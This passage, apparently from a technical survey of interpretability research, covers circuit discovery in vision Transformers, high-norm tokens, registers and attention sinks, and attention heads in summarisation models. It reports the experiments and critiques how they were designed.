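ViTs required two other changes. An image has hundreds of tokens, so the method averages each feature's activation over all of them. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes only a few seconds per image. Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, so the researchers extended an existing correction that removes or rescales some of the routes gradients take backwards through the model.

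They measured the circuits' faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(G)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score when only the circuit is left working, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with an empty circuit. For example, if the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The percentages below are areas under a curve over many circuit sizes, so they don't give the faithfulness of any one circuit.

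| Circuit faithfulness (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features ranked by effect on all later features | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features ranked by effect on the circuit | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Circuits built from features were much more faithful than circuits built from neurons. Most of the improvement over the simplest feature method came from correcting the gradients, which alone raised faithfulness by about 30 points in CLIP. An unreliable estimate of importance can therefore make a model's computation appear more spread out than it is.

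A circuit can have high faithfulness even if its edges are wrong, because the features in the last layer might restore the label regardless of which earlier features the method linked them to. The researchers therefore switched off the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. The score was about 54% for all three models, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This supports the links between layers, but the margin over random circuits is much smaller than it was for faithfulness. A test of whether the circuits were necessary was less informative, because removing random features destroyed 78% to 90% of the behaviour.

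One circuit, built from the three most important features in each layer, shows how a supervised ViT-B/16 classifies an image of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consists mainly of features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and features for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines the colour and the shape, and it persists to the final layer.

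Some edges in this circuit don't represent a new computation. Features joined by important edges often point in similar directions, as one would expect if the residual stream simply carries "green" forward from layer to layer. Edges where something changes, such as those leading into the Granny Smith feature, are more informative.

The same method can explain a feature instead of a label if we replace $m$ with that feature's activation. For a layer-3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the circuit starts with colour contrasts in layer 0. These feed a line detector in layer 1, which helps build a simpler curve detector in layer 2. Olah and colleagues had found a similar sequence in InceptionV1. Another layer-3 feature responds to the left side of objects. Its circuit combines sharply localised position detectors from layer 0 into a broader one in layer 1, but it also includes the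 SAE's reconstruction error in layer 2, so part of the circuit has no interpretation.

These examples are easy to follow partly because the circuits are small. The researchers interpreted each one by hand and note that two images of the same class may depend on different routes. The Granny Smith circuit is evidence about one photograph, and a red or sliced apple might produce a different circuit. The researchers also used these circuits to find and remove misleading features, such as graffiti in the "freight car" circuit, which a later section discusses.

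### From flames to "angry"

A picture can show an apple's colour and shape directly, but it can't show "angry" in the same way. Ding and colleagues asked whether image models reach such abstract concepts through concrete ones, as people do when they read flames above a face as anger. They call this metonymic grounding, after metonymy, the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it.

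The researchers selected 1,355 words that people had rated as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and collected 269,610 icons for them. Icons have little background, which makes their contents easier to annotate. They sorted the icons into those that represent the concept without its name, those that mainly spell out the name, and those that do both. They then traced circuits for 1,000 images of each type. OpenCLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the images and among its top five for 91.6%.

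The transcoders approximated CLIP's MLPs well on icons, although they were trained on photographs. Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, and the top prediction stayed the same for 90.2% of images.

Each circuit describes one image. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, averaged over patches. Starting from the concept's logit, the method follows every edge with a positive weight back towards the image. It gives the logit one unit of credit, which Ding and colleagues call MassFlow, and each node divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to their weights. For example, if "angry" receives 3 from "fire" and 1 from "face", then "fire" gets 0.75 and "face" 0.25. If "fire" in turn receives equal amounts from "red" and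 "orange", each gets 0.375. Ignoring negative edges keeps the graph simple, but it means that the circuit cannot show evidence against the concept.

The circuits had 162 features on average, ranging from 16 to 643. Features in the first half of the network received most of the credit, with peaks in layers 0 to 1 and 4 to 5. Features for visual properties such as colour and shape made up the largest share in every layer, but the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. This change was gradual, without separate stages for shapes, objects and ideas.

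Icons that spelled out the concept produced a different kind of path in CLIP, in which early features for properties such as "black" and "stroke" led to features for fonts and letters, and then to the answer. These paths formed a distinct cluster. They were much weaker in DINOv2, as one would expect from a model trained without captions. The comparison isn't exact, because DINOv2 has no text vector for a concept such as "angry". Ding and colleagues therefore had to construct its targets in other ways, such as by averaging the vectors of a concept's icons.

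Raters judged 300 links from the circuits and 75 links with the wrong target, to test whether the intermediate features were meaningfully related to the answers. Among the real links on which a majority of raters agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation to the target, compared with 22.9% of the mismatched ones. In 45.6% of these real links, the intermediate concept was a cue from the same object, event or situation as the target, which is the relation that metonymic grounding predicts. However, the naming method had already removed names that didn't fit each image, so the ratings support the named circuits more than the features alone.

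Ding and colleagues also compared each concept's importance in the circuits with how often it occurs alongside the target word in training captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07. They conclude that the circuits do not simply reflect word associations in captions. They may be right, but errors in naming the features would also weaken the correlation.

The intervention results are stronger. The researchers added random noise to the contributions of features on the paths with the most credit. At a moderately high noise level, disturbing features that held half the MassFlow made the correct answer about seven times less probable. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of the transcoder features are inactive on any given image, so many of the features in this control may have already contributed nothing. Comparing the circuit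 with equally active features outside it would be a fairer test.

A second experiment shows that the circuit cannot produce the answer by itself. With every other feature disrupted, the real circuit did about as badly as a random one of the same size. The researchers then restored outside features in order of activation. Restoring 3% of them recovered about half of the original logit, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. With a random circuit in place of the real one, the logit stayed low however many outside features they restored.

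Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement, but the complement may not be small. The transcoders have 589,824 features, of which about 5% are active on a typical image. If the 4% refers to all features outside the circuit, it amounts to more than 23,000 features and includes most of the active ones. The experiments support the claim that the concrete features matter for recognising abstract concepts, but they don't isolate a small mechanism that recognises "angry".

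### What happens to the individual patches?

None of these circuits starts from a particular patch. Vi-CD switches an edge on or off for all tokens at once. The feature circuits average over tokens, because tracing each token separately would be unmanageable. Between two layers of a ViT-B/16, information could pass between 38,809 ordered pairs of tokens (197 × 197), even before separating the features within each token.

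Averaging over patches removes information about where each feature occurs, although neighbouring patches often carry similar information. A picture of a red square and a blue circle could have the same average activations for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The same-different experiments showed that CLIP can learn to compare objects by colour and shape, so some of its computation must depend on which features occur together. Lepori and colleagues could study that computation because they intervened on the tokens of one object at a time.

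Attention is also hard to see in the feature circuits. In the residual replacement model, gradients pass through the attention heads and MLPs between two layers, so an edge's importance includes their effects. But the edge doesn't show which head moved the information or whether an MLP transformed it. The transcoder circuits represent the MLPs explicitly, but none of their nodes is an attention head. The label depends on how the class token interacts with the other tokens, which the residual replacement study leaves for future work.

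The path can therefore be partly traced. Vi-CD shows which components need to communicate, and the feature circuits suggest what kind of information passes from layer to layer. To find out which region of the image supplied that information, researchers still have to delete patches or intervene on individual tokens.

### Several circuits for one label

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different sample of 128 images each time. To compare two circuits for the same class, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in either. The result was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges each would share 150. Across all classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that begin at attention heads were the least stable.

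Żukowska and colleagues attribute this variation to redundancy in the model, not a failure of the method. In the zebra example, A and B do the same job, so a search that keeps A on some runs and B on others accurately reflects the model. The backup heads in language models and the partial compensation in CLIP's later layers are independent evidence of such redundancy.

But some of the variation probably comes from the sampling. Agreement between runs rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, although the model stayed the same. Greedy pruning can also amplify small differences, because each decision affects the edges that the search tests afterwards. Overlap scores alone can't separate these causes. A more direct test would remove two alternative edges from the full model, separately and then together, to see whether only the joint removal does much damage.

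Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the variation by keeping only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the images. Their method works with any discovery algorithm. It draws 1,000 random subsets of the images, leaving out each image with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and runs the algorithm on every subset. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If it is missing from more than that share, the method certifies that it lies outside the circuit. In all other cases the method abstains and leaves the component out. The guarantee covers up to

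$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one image. In their main image experiments, $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95, so $r = \lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$.

The formula holds because each image appears in only 40% of the subsets, so replacing one can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With two edits, up to 64% of the subsets could contain a changed image, and the majority would no longer be guaranteed. This arithmetic shows only that the component keeps its majority, although Anani and colleagues present the guarantee as an unchanged circuit. After an edit, a component might fall from 96% to 56% and so miss the 95% threshold for certification.

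A guarantee against one edit is narrow, because two samples of 128 photographs may have no image in common. Guarantees against more edits require deleting more images. With $\tau$ still at 0.95, protection against 59 edits would mean leaving out 99% of the images in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. Anani and colleagues find experimentally that their circuits are usually more stable than ordinary ones when they repeat the search on quite different images of the same classes, but the theorem doesn't cover this result.

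The guarantee also applies to the discovery procedure rather than to the truth of the explanation, so an algorithm that always selected the same wrong component would receive a certificate for it. Redundancy can also leave useful components uncertified. If the search in the zebra example chose head A in half of the runs and head B in the other half, certification would abstain on both. The certified circuit would then contain C but no component that supplies it with information about stripes.

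Abstaining seems to remove some misleading parts of a circuit. In a circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, certified circuits in the convolutional network ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. The researchers also tested a ViT, but their main image results come from convolutional networks.

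The accuracy figures have the same weakness as Vi-CD's, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify, the full model scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%. Anani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept itself. But removing the components that support competing classes would also raise the score. And a circuit that classifies these photographs correctly is not a faithful account of a model that nearly always gets them wrong.

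## Why do some patch tokens stop describing their patch?

In many ViTs, a few patch tokens stop describing their patch, so intervening on one of them doesn't show whether that region of the image mattered. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across these tokens while using LOST, a program that finds objects in images from a ViT's internal features. LOST worked well on DINO but poorly on its successor, DINOv2. In DINOv2's last layer, the class token attended strongly to a few scattered patches, mostly in plain background.

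### Large vectors in empty places

The tokens at these patches have very large norms. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% of them exceed 150. Darcet and colleagues found that the high norms appear around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. The affected patches look very similar to their four neighbours, so the model can discard what they show without losing much information about the image.

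To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens.

| Probe on the largest DINOv2 | Normal patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| Correct class, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Correct class, aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
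| Correct class, cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Probes recovered less information about the patch from high-norm tokens than from other tokens, but more about the whole image. The gap in whole-image information was widest for aircraft and cars, probably because a single patch of wing or door rarely identifies the aircraft or car model. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained ViTs recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probes show that this information is present, but they don't show whether the ViT uses it.

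*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the tests on more models. High-norm tokens again gave better ImageNet classification than normal ones, both in the largest DINOv2 (68.3% against 50.0%) and, by about 10 points, in smaller versions of OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III. The loss of information about position was less general. In the base-size OpenCLIP, the probe located 8.2% of high-norm tokens and 6.8% of normal ones, so neither contained much of this information.

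Model size also matters less than it first appeared. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the three largest DINOv2 models, but the base-size OpenCLIP has at least as many as a much larger version. High-norm tokens behave differently in PVT, a Transformer that lowers the resolution of its patch grid from stage to stage. A probe on these tokens identified their positions perfectly, and they were worse than normal tokens for classification.

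### Registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding registers, extra tokens that the model processes along with the image and discards at the end. Training sets their starting vectors, which are the same for every image. The researchers trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without four registers, which add less than 2% to the computation. With registers, none of the three models had high-norm patch tokens, and the bright spots in the attention maps disappeared.

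In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers. In a version trained with one register, a probe on that register classified 71.1% of aircraft correctly, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patch tokens in the version without registers. The other patch tokens kept about as much local information as before.

The researchers expected the largest benefits in dense prediction, which requires an answer for every part of an image. DINOv2's score for outlining objects on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its depth-estimation error fell from 0.378 to 0.366. The other two models' outlining scores rose by at most 0.2. LOST improved much more, with its rate of correctly located objects on a standard photo collection rising from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III.

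With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For this model, the researchers ran LOST on the attention heads' values. Even without registers, the outliers were barely visible there, although they were clearly visible in the queries and keys. A head could therefore attend strongly to an outlier token and still copy very little from it.

### The neurons that create the outliers

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model and doesn't show how the high norms arise. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) measured the highest patch norm after each attention block and MLP in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, using 1,000 images. The norms jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and strong attention from the class token followed. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the outlier patches.

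The researchers then searched the earlier layers for neurons with the highest average activation at outlier positions. They selected ten, which they called register neurons, and tested whether these neurons determine where outliers appear. For each one, they copied its highest activation in the image to a randomly chosen patch and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The chosen patch acquired the high norm and drew the class token's attention, while the original outliers disappeared. Applying the same edit to random neurons had little effect, even with the register neurons' high activations. Unlike random neurons, register neurons have unusually large output weights in a few dimensions of the residual stream.

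Moving an outlier to a chosen patch also erases what that patch showed, which is causal evidence for the loss of local information. CLIP often misclassifies an object when an attacker writes a misleading word on it. Moving the outliers onto the word reduced the success rate of these attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word with a uniform colour (7.6%).

Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers out of the image, into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This test-time register requires no training. In DINOv2-Large, where they edited 45 neurons, it worked about as well as trained registers:

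| DINOv2-Large | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining score | Depth error | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| Test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so the small differences between the last two rows may be due to chance. In OpenCLIP, the test-time register barely changed these scores.

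The norms in DINOv2-Large rise in layer 17 and fall again in the last layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output, which may explain why they found that some patches in that model drew heavy attention without having a high norm.

Researchers usually name neurons and features by looking at the images that activate them most strongly, but this can mislead them about register neurons. They would see patches of plain background and might call the neuron a background detector. Jiang and colleagues argue that a register neuron's role is unrelated to any particular image feature, so correlating its activity with image content would not reveal that role.

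### Sinks in language models

Language models have similar tokens. An attention sink is a token that many other tokens attend to heavily, regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is an entry in a token's vector that is far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the two usually occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were massive, and they were always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

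The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. When a head in a summarisation model attends to it, the head may therefore not be selecting content. The position isn't fixed, however. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when Mistral-7B is run without its special start token, it has massive activations at the first delimiter instead.

In language models, as in ViTs, MLPs create the extreme values. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values to one or two early MLPs in Llama and Qwen models. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers until components near the end add values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer.

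Normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. The models multiply each vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, by $\sqrt{d}/\|h\|$ before every component. Two made-up tokens with four entries each show the effect:

$$(0.3, -0.2, 0.4, 100) \rightarrow (0.006, -0.004, 0.008, 2)$$

$$(-0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 100) \rightarrow (-0.010, 0.002, 0.004, 2)$$

Only the last entry is still large, and it is the same in both tokens, so attention heads compute almost the same key and value from each. ViTs also normalise their tokens, so the same effect may partly explain why a high-norm patch token contains so little information about its patch.

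### Memory or constant?

If these tokens serve as a memory, replacing their contents with an average should damage the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in LLaMA2-7B. Setting the massive activations to zero lowered average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, whereas setting them to their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

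The same researchers found this pattern in CLIP. They also took DINOv2 models trained with registers and replaced each register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, so that the registers could not hold any information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in any of the four model sizes.

Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, which they averaged over 1,000 images and kept the same for every input. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained.

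High-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, but ImageNet classification doesn't seem to depend on that information. The memory account could still hold for other tasks, since neither replacement test on image models measured dense prediction.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap by measuring how interventions change the final patch tokens. It distinguishes two uses of a sink. In the first, a head has nothing to add to a token, but its attention weights must sum to 1, so it can attend to a sink whose value is close to zero. If the sink's value is zero and it receives 98% of the attention, only 2% is left to bring in anything else. In the second, called a broadcast, the sink has a value of normal size, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

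The largest DINOv2 model has both kinds of sink. Sinks with near-zero values occur mainly in early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in deeper ones. Setting a near-zero value to exactly zero barely changed the final patch tokens, whereas replacing it with an ordinary value changed them much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a substantial effect, but substituting a sink value from another image had a much smaller one. In the heads tested, the broadcast value therefore seems to be mostly the same for every image.

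Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in registers too, but registers may do more than replace the outliers. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), features in registers correspond more to high-level visual concepts, and those in high-norm patch tokens more to texture and structure. Ablating the register features also disrupted the model's representations more. The disruption alone doesn't show that the model uses the concepts, because removing a constant that the model needs could have the same effect.

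### Which causes have researchers tested?

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, contrasts the early positions of sinks in text with their background positions in images. The other main differences and similarities are:

| | Language models | Vision Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual position | First token, sometimes delimiters | Background patches, which vary by image |
| Where large values emerge | Early layers | Usually middle layers |
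| Component that creates them | MLP | MLP |
| Largest single entries | Thousands | Below about 500 |
| Effect of using average values | Negligible | Negligible for classification |

One explanation for both is that attention needs a constant and the standard design doesn't provide one. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A version with an extra token at the start of the text still developed them. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in a small language model, because the researchers changed the proposed cause during training.

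Fesser and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on a large ViT, adding gates that let heads reduce their own output without a sink whose value is near zero. Such sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. Removing one use of sinks increased the other, so the need for a constant is unlikely to be the whole explanation in ViTs.

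Massive activations are not essential for sinks either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing the normalisation in a language model can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. When Jiang and colleagues edited ViTs to move the high norm, the attention moved too, but a model trained differently might form sinks without high norms.

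The role of the training objective is less certain. DINO and the masked autoencoder MAE have no high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that MAE lacks them because its training rewards only local predictions. But these models also differ in other ways, and Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open question.

Vision-language models allow a more direct comparison, because a language model processes the tokens from an image encoder. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found strong sinks among the image tokens in seven of ten such models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. This suggests that the language model largely determines whether sinks form, although the two systems' training may also differ.

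The image encoder can also contribute sinks. In a version of LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues found that outliers from the encoder drew the language model's attention, and that adding a test-time register to the encoder removed those spots from the attention map. *Mind the Spike* (2026) therefore separates sinks that begin as high-norm tokens in the encoder from those that the language model creates. Researchers who want a cleaner attention map need to know where a sink began, because a register in the encoder can't remove one that forms in the language model.

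## How does a summarisation model choose what to include?

A summariser has no single output that shows which content it chose, unlike an image classifier, whose circuit ends in a single score. Suppose an article reports a factory fire, its cause and three deaths. One good summary might begin "Three people died" and another "A fire broke out". A model that starts with "Three" has probably already chosen to include the deaths, but one that starts with "A" might mention them later or not at all. Activation patching usually compares two answers at a known position, but there is no obvious position at which to measure this choice. Researchers either score the whole summary, usually with ROUGE, or study its tokens one at a time.

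### Another meaning of "summarisation"

In circuit research, "summarisation" can also refer to a process inside a model as it reads. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that language models gather the sentiment of a phrase at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas and full stops. They called this the "summarization motif" and distinguished it from the task of summarising text.

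In one experiment, a story says that John hates parties and Mark loves them, then ends with "John feels very". The language model Pythia-2.8b should score "nervous" above "excited". Tigges and colleagues patched in values from a story with the opposite preferences, and kept the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not attend to other tokens instead. Patching the words before the commas reduced the gap between the two answers' scores by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. The relative effect of punctuation also grew with distance. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them with no irrelevant text added, but 1.15 times after the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens.

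The result was similar for real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

This finding makes attention maps in document summarisers harder to interpret. Some of their heads attend to punctuation, and these heads may be using content rather than grammar, because a comma's vector may contain the content of the clause before it. Tigges and colleagues studied sentiment in short texts, so their results don't show that models gather the main points of an article in the same way.

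### What attention heads look at

Early work on document summarisers looked for signs of content selection in attention maps. In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) examined a CopyTransformer trained to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles. Its encoder and decoder each have four layers of eight heads. One decoder head, the copy head, is specifically trained to copy words from the article.

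The maps showed one cross-attention head that seemed to attend to locations, and others that seemed to attend to people, organisations or days of the week. Training included no labels for these categories. But the patterns did not hold for every article. A head that usually attended to names did not do so in a story about queues for butter cookies in Hong Kong. In another article, a head for names highlighted lions, which have no names but play a similar role in the story.

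In a follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Baan and colleagues measured 32 encoder heads and 32 decoder cross-attention heads on 1,000 articles. Names made up about 10% of the tokens in an article, but some heads gave them more than 30% of their attention. Some decoder heads favoured nouns or punctuation, though they also spread much of their attention over other kinds of word. The clearest pattern was in relative position, with six heads giving their highest weight to a neighbouring token at least 80% of the time.

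The researchers then switched off one head at a time. Apart from the copy head, no head caused a statistically significant change in ROUGE-1. They also tested how many heads the model could lose together, by giving each head a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t^{*}) + \lambda L_C$$

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the $T$ tokens $w_t^{*}$ of the reference summary, $L_C$ estimates how many gates are open, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of keeping one open. With $\lambda = 3$, training closed 34 of the 64 gates, including the location head's, and ROUGE-1 barely changed.

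Baan and colleagues repeated these tests on a model with sparse attention. Except in the decoder's top layer, this model replaces softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero.

| CopyTransformer | Heads pruned | ROUGE-1 | Heads that matter when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 64 | 38.76 | Copy head only |
| Pruned | 34 of 64 | 38.67 | 6 |
| Sparse attention | 0 of 64 | 38.51 | 9 |
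| Sparse attention, pruned | 43 of 64 | 38.45 | not reported |

Sparse attention made the heads look more specialised and made more of them matter individually, yet even more of them could be pruned during training. One of the few encoder heads that survived attended almost exclusively to the word "the". A clear attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to a head's importance, except when the pattern is based on relative position. All the heads with this pattern survived pruning in the original model, and they made up most of the six heads that mattered afterwards.

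### What redundancy hides

The ablation result weakens the case, based on the attention map, that the location head supplies place names to the summary. However, removing a head may not reveal its contribution if other heads make the same one, especially when the test measures only the finished text. In a made-up example, three heads each add 3 points to the score for "Birmingham", and the next-best word, "London", has 5. Removing one head lowers "Birmingham" from 9 to 6, so the model still writes "Birmingham" and ROUGE stays the same. Removing two lowers it to 3, and the model writes "London".

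The pruning result has a different weakness. Because the gates close during training, the remaining heads can learn to do what the removed heads did. The result shows that a model with 30 of these heads can summarise about as well as one with 64, but it doesn't show that the original model made no use of the other 34.

Average ROUGE can also hide changes in content. Baan and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The two models averaged 38.76 and 38.81 on ROUGE-1, but their scores on the same article differed by eight points on average. If two models can write such different summaries and get almost the same average, removing a head could also change what a model includes without affecting its average. Counting the place names in summaries before and after ablation would have tested the location head more directly.

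The second model had a similar number of heads for relative position, but none for locations, so a location head is not necessary for this level of performance. The first model may still have relied on its location head, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

### Restricting what the heads can read

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, left the heads in place but restricted which words they could read. They used BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder Transformer, and changed the cross-attention formula to

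$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \tilde{m}\right)V, \qquad \tilde{m}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } i \text{ is salient} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the query for the next summary token, and "salient" means important enough to include. Softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of 0 and shares the attention among the remaining tokens. For example, if a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the second token changes the weights to about 0.71, 0 and 0.29. The change applies only while the model writes, so it requires no retraining of BART.

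Cao and Wang looked for the heads with the most influence on content. They marked words as salient by matching each article with its reference summary, then masked one head at a time and compared ROUGE with a baseline in which that head attended equally to every token. The gains were largest in the top layers. Masking several heads in the same layer helped more, and the best result on CNN/Daily Mail came from masking 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer. The effect of masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the heads do not select content independently.

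These gains overstate how much a head improves with better guidance. Suppose a model normally scores 40, scores 38 when one head attends equally to everything, and scores 41 when that head attends only to salient words. The measured effect is 3 points, but 2 of them arise because the equal-attention baseline scores below the normal model. The labels also come from the reference summary, so the mask reveals part of the answer.

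For a realistic test, Cao and Wang trained a separate model to predict salient words from the article alone. Masking with these predictions raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, masking hardly helped, with ROUGE-2 rising from 22.30 to 22.31. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries judged the version with masking more informative in 36.0% of ratings and the version without it in 19.3%, and saw no difference in the rest.

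For CNN/Daily Mail, the search for the best heads to mask chose every head in layer 1, the bottom layer in the paper's numbering. For the other two datasets, it chose 12 heads in layer 3. The first experiment would suggest masking different heads. One possible reason for the difference is that predicted labels contain mistakes. The top layers attend mostly to words that the model is about to copy, so wrongly hiding a word there may prevent the model from writing it. After a mistake in a lower layer, later layers can still read the word from the article.

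These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Baan and colleagues, because the two experiments test different things. Removing one head tests whether the model can manage without it while the other heads can still attend to the whole article. Masking many heads tests whether controlling what they attend to changes the summary, and the other heads in the layer can't supply the hidden words because most or all of them have the same restriction. A model can therefore depend on its cross-attention as a whole even if no single head is indispensable. The models also differ, since BART had extensive pretraining and the CopyTransformer did not.

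Masking shows that researchers can influence content through cross-attention, but it doesn't show how BART normally chooses content, because a separate model picks which words to mask. A mask also doesn't remove all information about the words it hides, because the encoder has already mixed information between tokens. A visible word's vector may therefore contain information about a hidden neighbour.

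Content selection is also only part of what a summariser learns. Cao and Wang trained BART on CNN/Daily Mail and tested it on New York Times articles, where its ROUGE-1 was 31.11. Masks from a predictor trained on New York Times examples raised this to 35.13, still far below the 53.00 that BART reached when trained on that newspaper.

### Article or language model?

Not every word of a summary reflects a choice from the article. After "United", a language model can predict "Nations" without reading the source. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, separated such words from those that need the article. For each token that a BART summariser wrote, they compared its predictions with those of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was the original BART language model, and the other was the same summariser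 without the article. The distance between two sets of predictions is

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_{i} |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $i$. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with no overlap. Xu and Durrett used these distances to sort the tokens into groups:

| What the prediction seems to rely on | Language model without article | Summariser without article | Share of tokens on XSum |
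|---|---|---|---|
| The article | Disagrees | Disagrees | 69.6% |
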